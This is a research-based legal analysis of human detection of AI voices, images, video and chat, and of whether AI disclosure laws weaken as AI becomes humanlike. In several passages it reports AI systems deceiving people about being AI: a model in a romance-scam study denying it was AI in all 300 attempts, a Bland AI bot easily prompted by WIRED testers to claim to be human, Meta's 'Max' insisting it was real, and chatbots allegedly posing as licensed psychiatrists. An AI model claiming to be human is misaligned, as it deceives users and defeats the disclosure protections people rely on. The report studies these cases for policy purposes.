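People recognize generic AI voices more easily than *voice clones*, which software makes from recordings of a particular person. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 50 listeners human recordings, clones and generic AI voices, all reading single sentences. Listeners judged 72 percent of the human recordings, 70 percent of the clones and 39 percent of the generic voices to be human. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, which may have made the real speakers sound less human.

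In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found somewhat better recognition. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and asked 300 listeners to label individual clips. Listeners correctly labeled 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge. The average clip lasted about five seconds, so a whole telephone call might give people more evidence.

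In the largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated an online listening game from 2021 and collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on 138 voice systems. Players recognized 71.2 percent of the fake clips, almost the same as the 72.9 percent in 2021, but only 64.1 percent of the real ones, down from 72.7 percent.

Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but trust real speech less. Their results also suggest that people got worse at telling the two apart. Players in the second game called more real voices fake but didn't catch more fakes. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes too. The decline may partly reflect harder material, because the second game covered many more voice systems.

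The average also includes older technology that a business would be unlikely to buy. Players recognized about three-quarters of the clips from one traditional type of system, but only 61.3 percent of those from commercial services. The commercial figure is close to the 62 percent average for audio that Alexander Diel and colleagues calculated in a 2024 review of 56 papers. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), that average comes from only eight results and is quite uncertain.

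Two smaller pieces of evidence need more caution. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants did worse than chance when judging the opening seconds of scam calls, but there were only 22 of them. Radio Ink's *Study* reports that 1,326 radio listeners gave a human announcer and an AI version nearly identical ratings for trust, energy and likability. Listeners can recognize an artificial voice and still like it, so these ratings don't establish the article's claim that they couldn't tell the two apart.

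### Spoken conversation

An AI telephone assistant has to both sound like a person and respond to callers. In the experiment closest to the clinic's case, judges usually recognized the AI. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded volunteers in dialogues of 20 to 60 seconds with nine AI systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then played these dialogues, along with conversations between humans, to 397 judges. Depending on the system, judges mistook the AI for a human in 7 to 31 percent of cases. They correctly identified the human speakers in 70 percent of the Chinese dialogues and 87 percent of the English ones.

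The systems mostly sounded artificial because of how they spoke, not what they said. They remembered earlier remarks and stayed logical almost as well as human speakers, but their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they seldom breathed audibly or said "um". The clinic's flawed version made similar slips. Text-to-speech software working from a script produced more convincing dialogues than most of the conversational systems did, so the sound of the voice was only part of the difficulty.

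The results may not carry over to a real call. The judges only listened, so they could concentrate on the voice, whereas a caller is also thinking about the appointment. But the researchers also evened out the pauses between speakers, which hid delays that a caller might have noticed. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have had more than a year since then to work on these faults. Few controlled studies have tested newer assistants on live telephone calls, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence for judging laws that apply to such calls.

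### Faces, images and video

Results for still images depend heavily on which images the researchers choose. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), participants correctly identified 84.7 percent of the portraits made by two leading image generators of mid-2025 and 85.7 percent of the real photographs. But Pavão (2025) deliberately selected difficult pictures for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and the 165 participants were right only 54 percent of the time.

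Pavão's approach may be closer to what people see in practice, because an advertiser can also generate many pictures and publish the most convincing one. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a review of nine studies of fake faces, similarly found that untrained people often perform near chance on high-quality examples. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites research on everyday scenes in which people were substantially worse at recognizing AI images from more advanced models.

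How well people recognize AI video depends partly on how it was made. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people real footage and clips from three kinds of AI generation. Participants recognized 79 percent of the clips in which AI had animated a still image, but only 43 percent of those generated from a written description. They correctly identified 64 percent of the real footage, and often mistook real nature scenes for AI. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 participants were right 75.3 percent of the time, although subtle edits to real video were harder to spot. The two studies used different clips, so comparing them does not show that people have become worse at recognizing AI video.

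The following table puts some of these results on one scale. The closer the two percentages in each row are, the worse participants were at telling AI from the real thing.

| Material | AI taken for human or real | Real examples taken for human or real | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat with GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | Jones and Bergen |
| Voice clones, single sentences | 70% | 72% | Lavan and colleagues |
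| Generic AI voices, single sentences | 39% | 72% | Lavan and colleagues |
| Voices from commercial services | 39% | 64% | Müller and Choong |
| Recorded spoken conversation | 7–31% | 70–87% | Li and colleagues |
| Portraits | 15% | 86% | *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* |
| Video from a written description | 57% | 64% | Sarfraz and colleagues |
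| Video from a still image | 21% | 64% | Sarfraz and colleagues |

People who are looking for AI can still often recognize it in spoken conversation with 2025 systems, in ordinary AI portraits and in animated still images. They can also find clues in generic synthetic voices and in chatbots without a persona. They are poor at recognizing good voice clones, chatbots that play a convincing character and video generated from a written description.

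### People who are not looking for AI

People who haven't been warned that they may be talking to an AI can fail to recognize one even after a week of conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on romance scams in which 22 volunteers were told that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week, without knowing that one was an AI. Some had moments of doubt, but nearly all decided that the AI was human. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, participants accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today".

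The researchers then revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. They suggest that hindsight explains this, because people reinterpret oddities once they know the truth. The question had also become easier because there were only two partners to choose from, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers. The participants had apparently seen enough to recognize the AI but did not use what they had seen until they had a reason to look. Whether the law should expect a reasonably observant person to have looked remains an open question.

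Asking the AI directly would not have helped these participants. The researchers had instructed it to deny being an AI, and when they tried the same instructions on three models, none admitted being one in any of 300 attempts. The participants were few and came mostly from a university community, so the study shows that an AI can go unrecognized for a week, but not how often this happens among the general public.

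In a separate experiment, Barrington and colleagues played people two clips and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When one clip was the real speaker and the other was a clone of their voice, listeners said it was the same person about 80 percent of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites research in which telling people beforehand that they might hear synthetic speech affected whether they recognized it.

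A call in Brisbane is closer to the clinic's situation. An AI "real estate assistant" that called itself Daniel phoned a radio host shortly before a broadcast. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) reports that she took several minutes to realize she was not speaking to a person. This is only one call, and she did eventually notice, but a patient booking a routine appointment may have hung up by then.

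People who have not been warned about AI also seem to mistake humans for it less often. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between human counselors and clients of a crisis helpline in India. Clients voiced a suspicion of AI in only 1.5 percent of the conversations, whereas players of the listening game called 36 percent of real voices fake. The helpline figure omits clients who kept their suspicions to themselves, and automated messages at the start of many chats may have prompted some of the suspicion. The difference is still so large that most people probably do not wonder whether they are talking to AI unless something makes them.

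Laboratory results therefore probably overstate how often people recognize AI in everyday life. However, most laboratory clips last seconds, while a real caller can listen for minutes and ask awkward questions, which helps only if the caller becomes suspicious.

### Who does better, and does training help?

Experience with AI is the most consistent advantage in telling AI from humans. In Li and colleagues' test of spoken conversation, the judges most familiar with AI were right 78.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent for the least familiar. In the 2023 Turing test, people who knew more about language models also did better. Self-described technology experts in the listening game had a smaller advantage, with a median score of 72 percent compared with about 67 percent for everyone else.

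The evidence on age is mixed. Younger judges did better with spoken conversation, but Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77. Müller and Choong also found none, though their players were mostly young. Older listeners and non-native speakers did worse in the 2021 version of the game, so any disadvantage may depend on the recordings and the participants.

Researchers know much less about people whom the law treats as vulnerable. The main studies of voice clones recruited only adults, and Lavan and colleagues accepted only native English speakers who reported no hearing difficulties. Their results cannot show how a child or a patient with hearing loss would respond to the clinic's assistant. On the Indian helpline, people under 25 were more likely than others to suspect AI, but everyone who suspected it was wrong, so this is not evidence that younger people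 are better at detecting AI.

Training has modest and inconsistent effects:

- Players of the listening game learned the right answer after every clip. Their accuracy rose from 67 percent in the first five rounds to 71 percent after more than fifteen, then leveled off. Some of the gain may have come from weaker players dropping out.
- *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not help them tell which voices were AI.
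- With faces, *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) describes an experiment in which three kinds of training all improved recognition. The faces came from StyleGAN, an older type of generator.

By comparison, people have little chance to learn to tell AI from humans in everyday life. A caller who mistakes the clinic's AI assistant for a human receptionist usually never finds out, and so can't learn from the mistake.

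### Does expecting AI help people recognize it?

Many people expect to meet AI in customer service, although the available surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Answering Service Care's *Robots Reveal Yourself* reports that eight in ten Americans believe businesses use undisclosed AI in customer service. In Invoca's *AI in Customer Experience* (2026), a survey of 700 buyers, 37 percent said they had realized only afterwards that they had been dealing with an AI. Another 14 percent weren't sure, and 49 percent said an AI had never fooled them. That last figure is hard to interpret because it would include anyone who never discovered their mistake.

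These surveys measure awareness, which doesn't necessarily improve recognition. The share of clients on the Indian helpline who suspected AI rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025, though every counselor was human. Clients often became suspicious when a counselor gave repetitive replies or didn't answer a question, which busy humans also do. Landymore, citing Bloomberg, describes call-center workers whose customers accuse them of being bots and hang up.

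Convincing AI can also make real people seem less human. In two experiments by Lavan and colleagues, different listeners heard the same human recordings. Those who heard them alongside generic AI voices judged 81 percent to be human, compared with 62 percent for those who heard them alongside voice clones.

A rough calculation shows that most suspicions of AI could be wrong when AI answers few calls. Suppose an AI answers 100 of 1,000 calls to a city's clinics, and callers tell AI voices from human ones as accurately as players of the listening game told commercial AI voices from real ones. Callers would recognize about 61 of the AI calls but also suspect AI in about 323 of the 900 calls answered by people, so only about one suspicion in six would be correct. If an AI answered 500 of the calls, most suspicions would be correct because more of the calls would involve AI, but callers would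 still miss 39 of every 100 AI calls.

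## Which legal tests weaken as AI becomes more humanlike?

The worry about ordinary-person tests is that they protect people less as AI becomes more humanlike, because they depend on what people notice, and people notice AI less often when it seems more human.

The first premise is true by definition, and the detection experiments broadly support the second. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because it also depends on what the law does when people fail to notice the AI. In Maine, the clinic must disclose its AI assistant because callers are likely not to recognize it as AI. In Utah, the duty arises in an ordinary transaction only if the caller asks, and a caller who doesn't suspect an AI doesn't ask.

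### How each trigger moves

A law that requires disclosure when people may be misled covers more systems as AI becomes harder to recognize. Maine's law therefore covers the version of the clinic's system that is indistinguishable from a human, but not the robotic one. A law that exempts obvious AI also covers more systems as they become more humanlike, because fewer qualify for the exemption.

In 2025, California legislators considered a test of this kind in AB 410, a bill to amend the state's 2018 bot law. The bill at first covered bots in general. According to an Assembly committee analysis, its author then agreed to limit it to bots that a reasonable person "could believe is a human being", which would exclude cartoon characters in video games. "Could believe" is an easy condition to meet, so the bill would have covered more bots as the technology improved. It would also have dropped the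 2018 law's intent test.

An intent test need not change as AI becomes more humanlike, because it concerns what the operator wants, not what callers notice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) expected the new California law's intent wording to make cases harder to win, and humanlike AI could make intent even harder to prove. When natural voices were rare, a clinic that paid extra for one gave some hint of its motive. If every vendor supplies a natural voice by default, the clinic can answer that it bought the standard product.

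Some design choices may still reveal a motive. The Assembly analysis describes a demonstration by the startup Sesame AI of a synthetic voice designed to imitate breathing, chuckle and stumble over words. But these features also make a voice more pleasant to listen to, and a vendor's reasons for adding them don't prove what the clinic intended.

The table shows the direction in which each trigger moves.

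| Trigger | Effect on paper | Likely effect in practice |
|---|---|---|
| If people may be misled (Maine) | Widens | More businesses owe a notice, but fewer callers can tell when one is missing |
| Unless obvious (EU AI Act) | Widens, because the exception shrinks | The same, and providers may rely on old assessments |
| If people are misled on a point that matters to them (general deception law) | Widens on the first condition, may narrow on the second | Depends on the service |
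| On request (Utah, ordinary transactions) | Wording stays the same | Weakens, because fewer people ask |
| Intent to mislead (California, 2018) | Stays the same | Little change, though intent may become harder to prove |

### Why on-request rules weaken

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people call the clinic in Utah and the on-request rule applies. With the robotic version of the assistant, 200 callers ask whether they are talking to a machine, but with the indistinguishable version only 30 do. The law then requires 30 disclosures instead of 200, even though it hasn't changed and the clinic complies with it on every call.

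The rule also does little for the callers who most need disclosure. Most of the 200 callers who ask the robotic version whether it is an AI already know that it is. The 970 who don't ask the indistinguishable version include nearly everyone who has mistaken it for a human receptionist.

Utah's 2025 amendments made its AI disclosure rule depend more on how humanlike the AI sounds. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the amendments specified that a person's request to know whether they are dealing with AI must be clear and unambiguous. This favors callers with a strong suspicion over those with a faint doubt. As AI voices improve, more of the callers who still have doubts will have only faint ones.

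Growing awareness of AI could offset part of the decline by leading more people to ask whether a telephone voice is human. In this example, the share of callers who ask would have to rise from 3 percent to 20 percent to restore the original number of disclosures. Clients of the Indian crisis helpline voiced more suspicion over time, but the share who did so peaked at only 2.6 percent.

Utah's safe harbor for businesses that disclose at the outset and throughout is a better response, because it gives them a reason to disclose before anyone asks. But that reason weakens as fewer people ask whether they are talking to an AI. A clinic that expects 30 such questions in 1,000 calls, and whose assistant answers them truthfully, faces little risk of enforcement and so gains little from the safe harbor.

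The rule also depends on a truthful answer. The Assembly analysis recounts a 2024 test by the magazine *WIRED*, in which a customer service bot from Bland AI posed as a dermatology office. It was instructed to disclose that it was an AI, but the testers easily got it to claim to be human. A false answer would breach Utah's law, but a caller who believed it would have no reason to report it.

Utah's rule depends on consumers suspecting that they are dealing with AI and asking about it, so they should ask less often as AI becomes more humanlike, unless awareness of AI grows fast enough to make up for the lost suspicion. The size of the decline is a guess, because no one has published a count of how often Utah consumers ask, before or after the amendments.

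### When people expect an AI to answer

A humanlike AI can also become obvious again without any change in its voice, if people come to expect AI wherever they call. Suppose AI answers 70 percent of clinic lines, and an AI is 20 times as likely as a human to sound robotic. A caller who knows this starts with odds of 70 to 30 that an AI will answer. Hearing a robotic voice multiplies those odds by 20, to 1,400 to 30, or a probability of about 98 percent. A voice that gives no clue leaves the probability at 70 percent.

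Suppose also that a court treats an AI as obvious once the probability reaches 95 percent. No statute sets such a figure, but the word "obvious" implies some level of confidence.

| Share of clinic lines that use AI | Probability of AI after a robotic voice | Probability of AI after a voice that gives no clue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 70% | 98% | 70% |
| 97% | 99.8% | 97% |

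When 70 percent of lines use AI, the robotic voice passes the threshold but the indistinguishable one doesn't. At 97 percent, the indistinguishable voice passes too, only because callers expect an AI, since they can hear nothing artificial in it. Maine's test would also narrow, because it is hard to mislead a consumer who is nearly certain that an AI has answered.

This is not necessarily a loss, because a caller who really is 97 percent sure they are talking to an AI has little need of a notice. But a court that accepts awareness that AI is common in place of recognizing it on the call could credit callers with knowledge they don't have. Suppose 97 percent of clinic lines use AI, but the typical caller thinks only 40 percent do. If the AI sounds just like a human, that caller will still think a human is more likely. A judge who relied on the industry's figure would wrongly find that the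 AI was obvious to that caller.

The Commission's guidelines and the *Compass Banca* judgment both weigh against this step. But awareness and recognition differ by degree. The guidelines' example of a talking oven seems to depend on nobody expecting a person to speak through an oven. If people also stopped expecting to speak to a person at a clinic, a provider could use the oven example against the Commission.

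Disclosure laws also change what callers can infer when they hear no announcement. Suppose AI answers 970 of 1,000 calls and announces itself on 90 percent of them. That leaves 97 unannounced AI calls and 30 calls answered by people. A caller who hears a natural voice and no announcement should put the probability of AI at about 76 percent, well below the threshold. So as more businesses comply, it becomes harder for a business that doesn't announce its AI to argue that the AI was obvious.

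No court appears to have accepted awareness in place of recognition in an AI disclosure case, so this loss of protection remains a prediction. Businesses have made similar arguments, though, as ACT did in its comments on the Commission's draft.

### Assessments that go out of date

The assessment a provider needs for the EU's obviousness exception describes the system as it was on the day of the test. Suppose the clinic's vendor plays the robotic version to 100 listeners in January, and 98 are certain that it is an AI. In July, the vendor's speech software supplier releases a more natural voice. The January result in the vendor's file may no longer describe the system, even if the vendor hasn't changed its own code.

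*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) provides a small piece of evidence on how carefully businesses will do these assessments. The researchers followed an AI startup with about ten people in development and related roles as it worked through the AI Act's requirements. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer. To check compliance with Article 50(1), the company reviewed its chatbot and found that the feature's name, an AI icon and an introductory message already informed users. It recorded this in a file and changed nothing in the product. This took about two hours, compared with about 32 hours of work on a logging system that the developers wanted for their own purposes.

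Two hours may have been enough in that case, because the company relied on things it had put on the screen, which still work when the model improves. An assessment that relied on clumsy replies or a flat voice would go out of date much faster. The developers also worried about the burden of keeping technical documentation up to date, which suggests that a small company may be reluctant to repeat a check it considers finished. But this was one company, and the researchers reported only what it did within eight weeks of a planning workshop, which is too short to show whether anyone would look at the file again.

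The European Commission expects providers to keep people informed throughout a system's lifecycle, so an outdated assessment is no defense. The vendor can easily keep its assessment current by recording which voice model it tested and repeating the test when that model changes. The Commission also plans to review the guidelines in light of technological and social developments.

The weak point is that a market surveillance authority must ask for the file before it can discover that the file describes a voice the vendor no longer uses. Article 50 is still new, and no published decision appears to concern an outdated assessment.

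### People who never notice don't complain

Under the AI Act, authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from any affected person. Complaints are a poor guide to disclosure violations, because people have to discover that they mistook an AI for a human before they can complain.

In another illustration, 1,000 callers receive no notice. The flawed version fools 600 of them, and a third of those (200) later find out. The indistinguishable version fools all 1,000, but only 2 percent (20) ever find out. If one in ten of those who find out complains, the authority receives 20 complaints about the flawed version and two about the indistinguishable one. Complaints fall by 90 percent while the number of people fooled rises by two-thirds. The robotic version fools nobody and would produce no complaints, so an authority that relied on complaints could hardly tell it apart from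 the version that fools everyone.

The same problem affects private lawsuits, and reporting systems don't remove it. According to a California Senate committee analysis, the March 2018 version of the state's bot bill would have required online platforms to take users' reports of undisclosed bots, respond quickly and report regularly to the attorney general. The law that passed instead stated that it imposed no duty on platforms' service providers. In February 2026, Pennsylvania's governor opened a formal complaint process for AI chatbots, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Such a process helps people who suspect they spoke to a chatbot, but not those who think they spoke to a receptionist.

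Authorities can investigate services themselves instead of relying on users to notice an AI. Pennsylvania did so before suing the company behind Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's investigation found chatbots claiming to be licensed medical professionals, including one called "Emilie" that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist. An inspector who calls a clinic doesn't need to recognize an AI voice, because the authority can compare a recording of the call with the vendor's records.

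The Pennsylvania suit is an imperfect test of this approach. It concerns false claims to hold a medical license, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that the state brought it from the perspective of a professional licensing board, not under a new AI law. In late July 2026, Character.AI still had until September 1 to file its answer. The company was also easy to find, while thousands of clinics could be using undisclosed assistants without attracting attention.

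No enforcement data yet show complaints falling as AI improves, but the romance scam study gives some support for the first step. Nearly all the volunteers knew of no reason to complain until the researchers told them about the AI.

### If AI is as good as a human, does the difference matter?

General deception law also requires the consumer's mistake to be material, meaning likely to affect their decision, which could work against consumers as AI improves. Suppose a clinic's robotic-sounding phone AI keeps mishearing names, and 30 of every 100 callers would ask for a human if they knew it was AI. With a version that sounds human and makes no more errors than a receptionist, only six would ask if they knew. The clinic could then argue that nearly everyone would have booked the same appointment even if they had known.

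The argument that mistaking an AI for a person is harmless doesn't work against many of the newer statutes. DLA Piper observes that some state disclosure laws apply regardless of materiality, and Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act doesn't mention materiality. It matters for claims under the FTC Act and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, where better AI makes the mistake more likely but also makes it easier for the business to argue that no harm was done.

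Quality of service is only one reason people want a human. A caller may not want to describe an embarrassing symptom to software, or may want someone who can bend a rule and take responsibility for it. For some services, a better imitation makes mistaking software for a person matter more. A convincing fake partner on a dating site can keep a customer interested, and paying a membership fee, for much longer than a clumsy one.

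A business might look for support in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which reports an experiment on political and social influence. Before talking to a persuasive chatbot, some participants received no notice, some received a prominent notice that it was an AI, and others also learned of its persuasive purpose and instructions. The AI notice alone was "practically equivalent to no disclosure", with a shift of 13.1 points. Adding the purpose and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points.

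The experiment behind the first result measured how far a conversation persuaded people, not whether they would have started the conversation, paid for it or confided in the other party. A company could cite the result as evidence that people act the same whether or not they know they are talking to an AI, but the experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. Participants without a notice may also have assumed that they were talking to a chatbot, in which case the notice told them nothing new.

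No court appears to have held that an AI's identity is immaterial because the AI performs as well as a person. The prediction is most plausible for short, routine tasks like the clinic's bookings and least plausible for companionship and counseling.

### When the voice outweighs the notice

A disclosure law whose trigger widens as AI becomes more humanlike can still become less effective if the notice stays the same. Suppose the clinic's assistant always opens with "You've reached our AI assistant." The flawed version's later slips remind callers of that notice, while several minutes of warm, natural conversation with the indistinguishable version weaken the notice's effect. Under the net impression doctrine, an American court could find the notice sufficient for the flawed version but not for the indistinguishable one. A clear and conspicuous notice would satisfy Maine's chatbot section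 in both cases.

Chatbots have already contradicted their own labels. A July 2025 California Senate analysis of AB 410 quotes *WIRED*'s test of Meta's celebrity characters. The label "AI by Meta" appeared under each character's picture, and a disclaimer said that AI generated the messages. When the reporters asked a character called Max whether it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" Meta responded by pointing to its labels. The reporters knew what they were testing, so the exchange doesn't show that users believed Max.

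States have begun to treat a chatbot's human impression as a problem in itself. Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI in 2026, and its complaint refers to the service's "human-like design". Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. In New York, a bill that passed the state Senate on May 26, 2026 would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability under it merely by telling consumers that the chatbot is not human, according to the law firm Dechert. Both the complaint and the bill reflect doubt that disclosure is enough, though neither establishes that notices fail.

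Of the five ways a widening test can lose force, this one is the best supported, because the conflict between label and conversation has occurred. It is also the easiest for existing law to correct. The FTC's 2026 proposal and the EU guidelines both require more notice as the risk that people will be misled increases. A statute that prescribed a fixed sentence at a fixed moment would have to be amended to do the same.

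### Do flexible standards adapt better than fixed rules?

That flexibility is the main argument for keeping ordinary-person tests. On this view, legislators can't predict what AI will sound like in five years and a fixed rule would soon be out of date, so they should state a general standard and let courts apply it to each new system.

Economic research on legal drafting only partly supports this view. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards usually cost more to follow and apply because every business has to work out what a court would decide. People are also more likely to comply with a law if they can cheaply learn in advance what it requires.

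Rules are most useful for conduct that occurs often and in similar forms. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), an encyclopedia entry, uses the example of disposing of dry cleaning fluids. Many small firms face the same question, and it would be wasteful for each to commission its own study of the hazards. AI telephone assistants seem to present much the same situation.

A rule is cheaper overall than a standard when *n* × *d* is greater than *F*, where *F* is the extra cost of writing the rule, *d* is the extra cost of each decision under the standard, and *n* is the number of decisions. Suppose writing a good disclosure rule costs an extra €2 million and each test with listeners costs a provider €3,000. The rule is cheaper once there are 667 tests. If providers have to repeat the test after each of four voice updates a year, 167 providers would together reach that number in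 the first year. Frequent change can therefore favor a rule over a flexible standard, because it makes the standard more expensive to follow.

Kaplow also argues that rules can keep up with change. Legislators and agencies can revise them, as they often do with tax codes, and heavily rule-governed fields do not change much more slowly than negligence law, which relies on a general standard of care. A standard can change without an amendment, but the people using it then have to predict the change.

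California's experience shows that a widely supported revision can still fail. AB 410 passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2, Microsoft supported it, and the Senate committee's July analysis recorded no opposition. A committee nevertheless held it back in August 2025, leaving the 2018 law's intent test in place. New Jersey's fixed rule needs no update to cover more humanlike bots, but it applies only online, so a business can avoid it by moving the same conversation to the telephone. Kaplow similarly notes that a precise rule against fraud can help people plan their way around it.

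Standards involve delay too. Maine's test widens in principle as soon as a better voice comes out, but businesses learn how far only when a court or regulator decides a case. That may take a while if callers don't notice the AI and don't complain. If legislators had commissioned the same listening tests at the start, everyone would have had guidance in the meantime.

Whether a law weakens as AI improves is a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. Utah's on-request duty is close to a pure rule, since a business knows in advance exactly what it has to do when someone asks. It weakens because the duty doesn't apply when people fail to notice the AI and so don't ask. Maine's test is a standard, and it covers more cases as AI improves because a failure to notice triggers the duty.

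A standard can also become more like a rule over time. Kaplow says that precedent partly converts standards into rules, and that public statements by enforcement agencies can have a similar effect. The Commission's guidelines do this for Article 50(1) by telling makers of helpdesk chatbots and home appliances roughly how it applies to their products. An oven maker can rely on that guidance without testing listeners, as long as people still assume that the voice from an oven isn't a person talking to them.

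## Which disclosure rules do not depend on how humanlike the AI is?

A disclosure rule continues to apply as AI improves if it depends on a fact that an inspector can check without asking how the AI seems to people. Legislators have based such rules on whether a conversation uses AI, how much time has passed, which channel is used, and how software made a recording or image. These rules avoid listening tests and disputes about the average consumer, but they lead to other disputes, mostly about definitions and exemptions. The enacted rules mostly don't cover a clinic's AI assistant when a patient calls to book an appointment.

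### Disclosure whenever an AI takes part

The AI researcher Toby Walsh proposed the simplest version in his article "Turing's Red Flag" (2016). The title refers to Alan Turing, who suggested testing whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation, and to an 1865 British law that required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle. Under Walsh's proposal, designers would have to ensure that people were unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction.

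Only the duty of an AI to identify itself applies regardless of how humanlike it is. Each of the clinic's three versions would have to say at the start of the call that it is an AI. The design requirement depends on what people are likely to think, so the robotic version would meet it, but the version indistinguishable from a human might not, even if it announced that it was an AI. New Jersey has enacted an identification duty in its bot law, but only for online sales, advertising and elections.

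The drawback of Walsh's rule is that it covers every interaction, including those with a car's navigation voice or a chess program, which few people need a warning about. The red flag itself became unnecessary, and Parliament relaxed the requirement in 1878 and freed light vehicles from it in 1896. That history doesn't show that AI notices will seem just as quaint once everyone is used to AI, as an opponent of them could argue. However familiar such assistants become, a caller can't hear that the indistinguishable version is an AI in the way a pedestrian can see a car coming without a flag.

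### Notices at fixed intervals

According to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, New York, Connecticut and Washington require companion chatbots to give a disclosure at the beginning of an interaction and every three hours while it continues. New York doesn't require the opening disclosure more than once a day. Washington and Connecticut shorten the interval to one hour for minors. New York's law took effect in November 2025, Connecticut's SB 5 took effect in October 2026, and Washington's HB 2225 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

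Washington requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI "in all contexts" (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026), regardless of how humanlike they seem. California's SB 243, by contrast, applies a reasonable-person test to adults. In a conversation that runs from 7:00 to 11:30 p.m., an adult in Washington must get notices at 7:00 and 10:00, while a fifteen-year-old must get five, one at the start and one each hour after that.

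A regulator can check compliance with a timed-notice rule from the operator's logs, without finding anyone who was confused. But the notices are scheduled without regard to when confusion arises, so a user who becomes convinced after twenty minutes that a person has taken over could wait more than two hours for the next one. Washington's law partly deals with this by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, according to Mayer Brown (2026). An earlier version of the bill, Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, was stricter and would have required operators to "prohibit and prevent" such claims, including when a user asked.

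The intervals also need a definition of a continuing interaction. If a user leaves the app open during dinner and comes back an hour later, an operator could treat this as one conversation or two. In Washington, the choice affects whether the user gets a new opening notice. In New York, it affects only the three-hour clock, because one opening notice a day is enough. Applying a shorter interval to minors also requires some way of checking who is a minor, which a single interval for everyone would not.

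The intervals between notices would hardly matter for the clinic even if these laws covered it, because a booking call lasts a few minutes and only the opening notice would play.

### Calls with an artificial voice

American telephone law regulates some calls according to how the voice is produced. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". With some exceptions, a business needs a person's consent before calling them with such a voice. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A few weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in a primary.

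"Artificial" describes how the voice is produced, not how it sounds, so the Act treats all three versions of the clinic's assistant alike. The Act regulates the caller, so it doesn't protect a patient who phones the clinic. It does apply when the assistant phones patients to remind them of appointments, although the FCC's rules are less strict for some health care calls.

An artificial-voice message must identify the business responsible for the call at the start and give a telephone number, but it need not mention AI. An assistant that sounds perfectly human can lawfully open with "This is Park Street Clinic". In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose that a call uses AI. Consent is a poor substitute for that disclosure, because a patient who wrote a telephone number on a form last year may not know that software will be calling.

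The 2024 ruling also carries less weight in court than it once did. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute about unsolicited faxes, the Supreme Court held that the FCC's interpretation of the Act does not bind a federal trial court in a civil enforcement suit. The court must reach its own interpretation of the Act, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. A company sued over AI calls can therefore argue that Congress did not have AI-generated speech in mind when it passed the Act in 1991.

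That argument looks weak, because a software-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. A defendant would have a better case if a human agent did the talking and software only changed the agent's accent during the call. Courts will probably get to decide such questions, since people who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to three times that if the violation was willful.

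### Marks that machines can read

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The duty applies to text, images, audio and video, whether the output is a crude cartoon or a convincing photograph. There are exceptions for AI that only assists with standard editing, AI that doesn't substantially alter the user's input, and some law enforcement uses.

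The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues object in *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) that the Act gives none of these words a working definition. A provider can't tell from the Act alone whether its *watermark*, a signal hidden in the content, is robust enough. Ordinary compression, cropping or conversion to another file format can damage a watermark, and one company's detection software may not recognize another company's mark.

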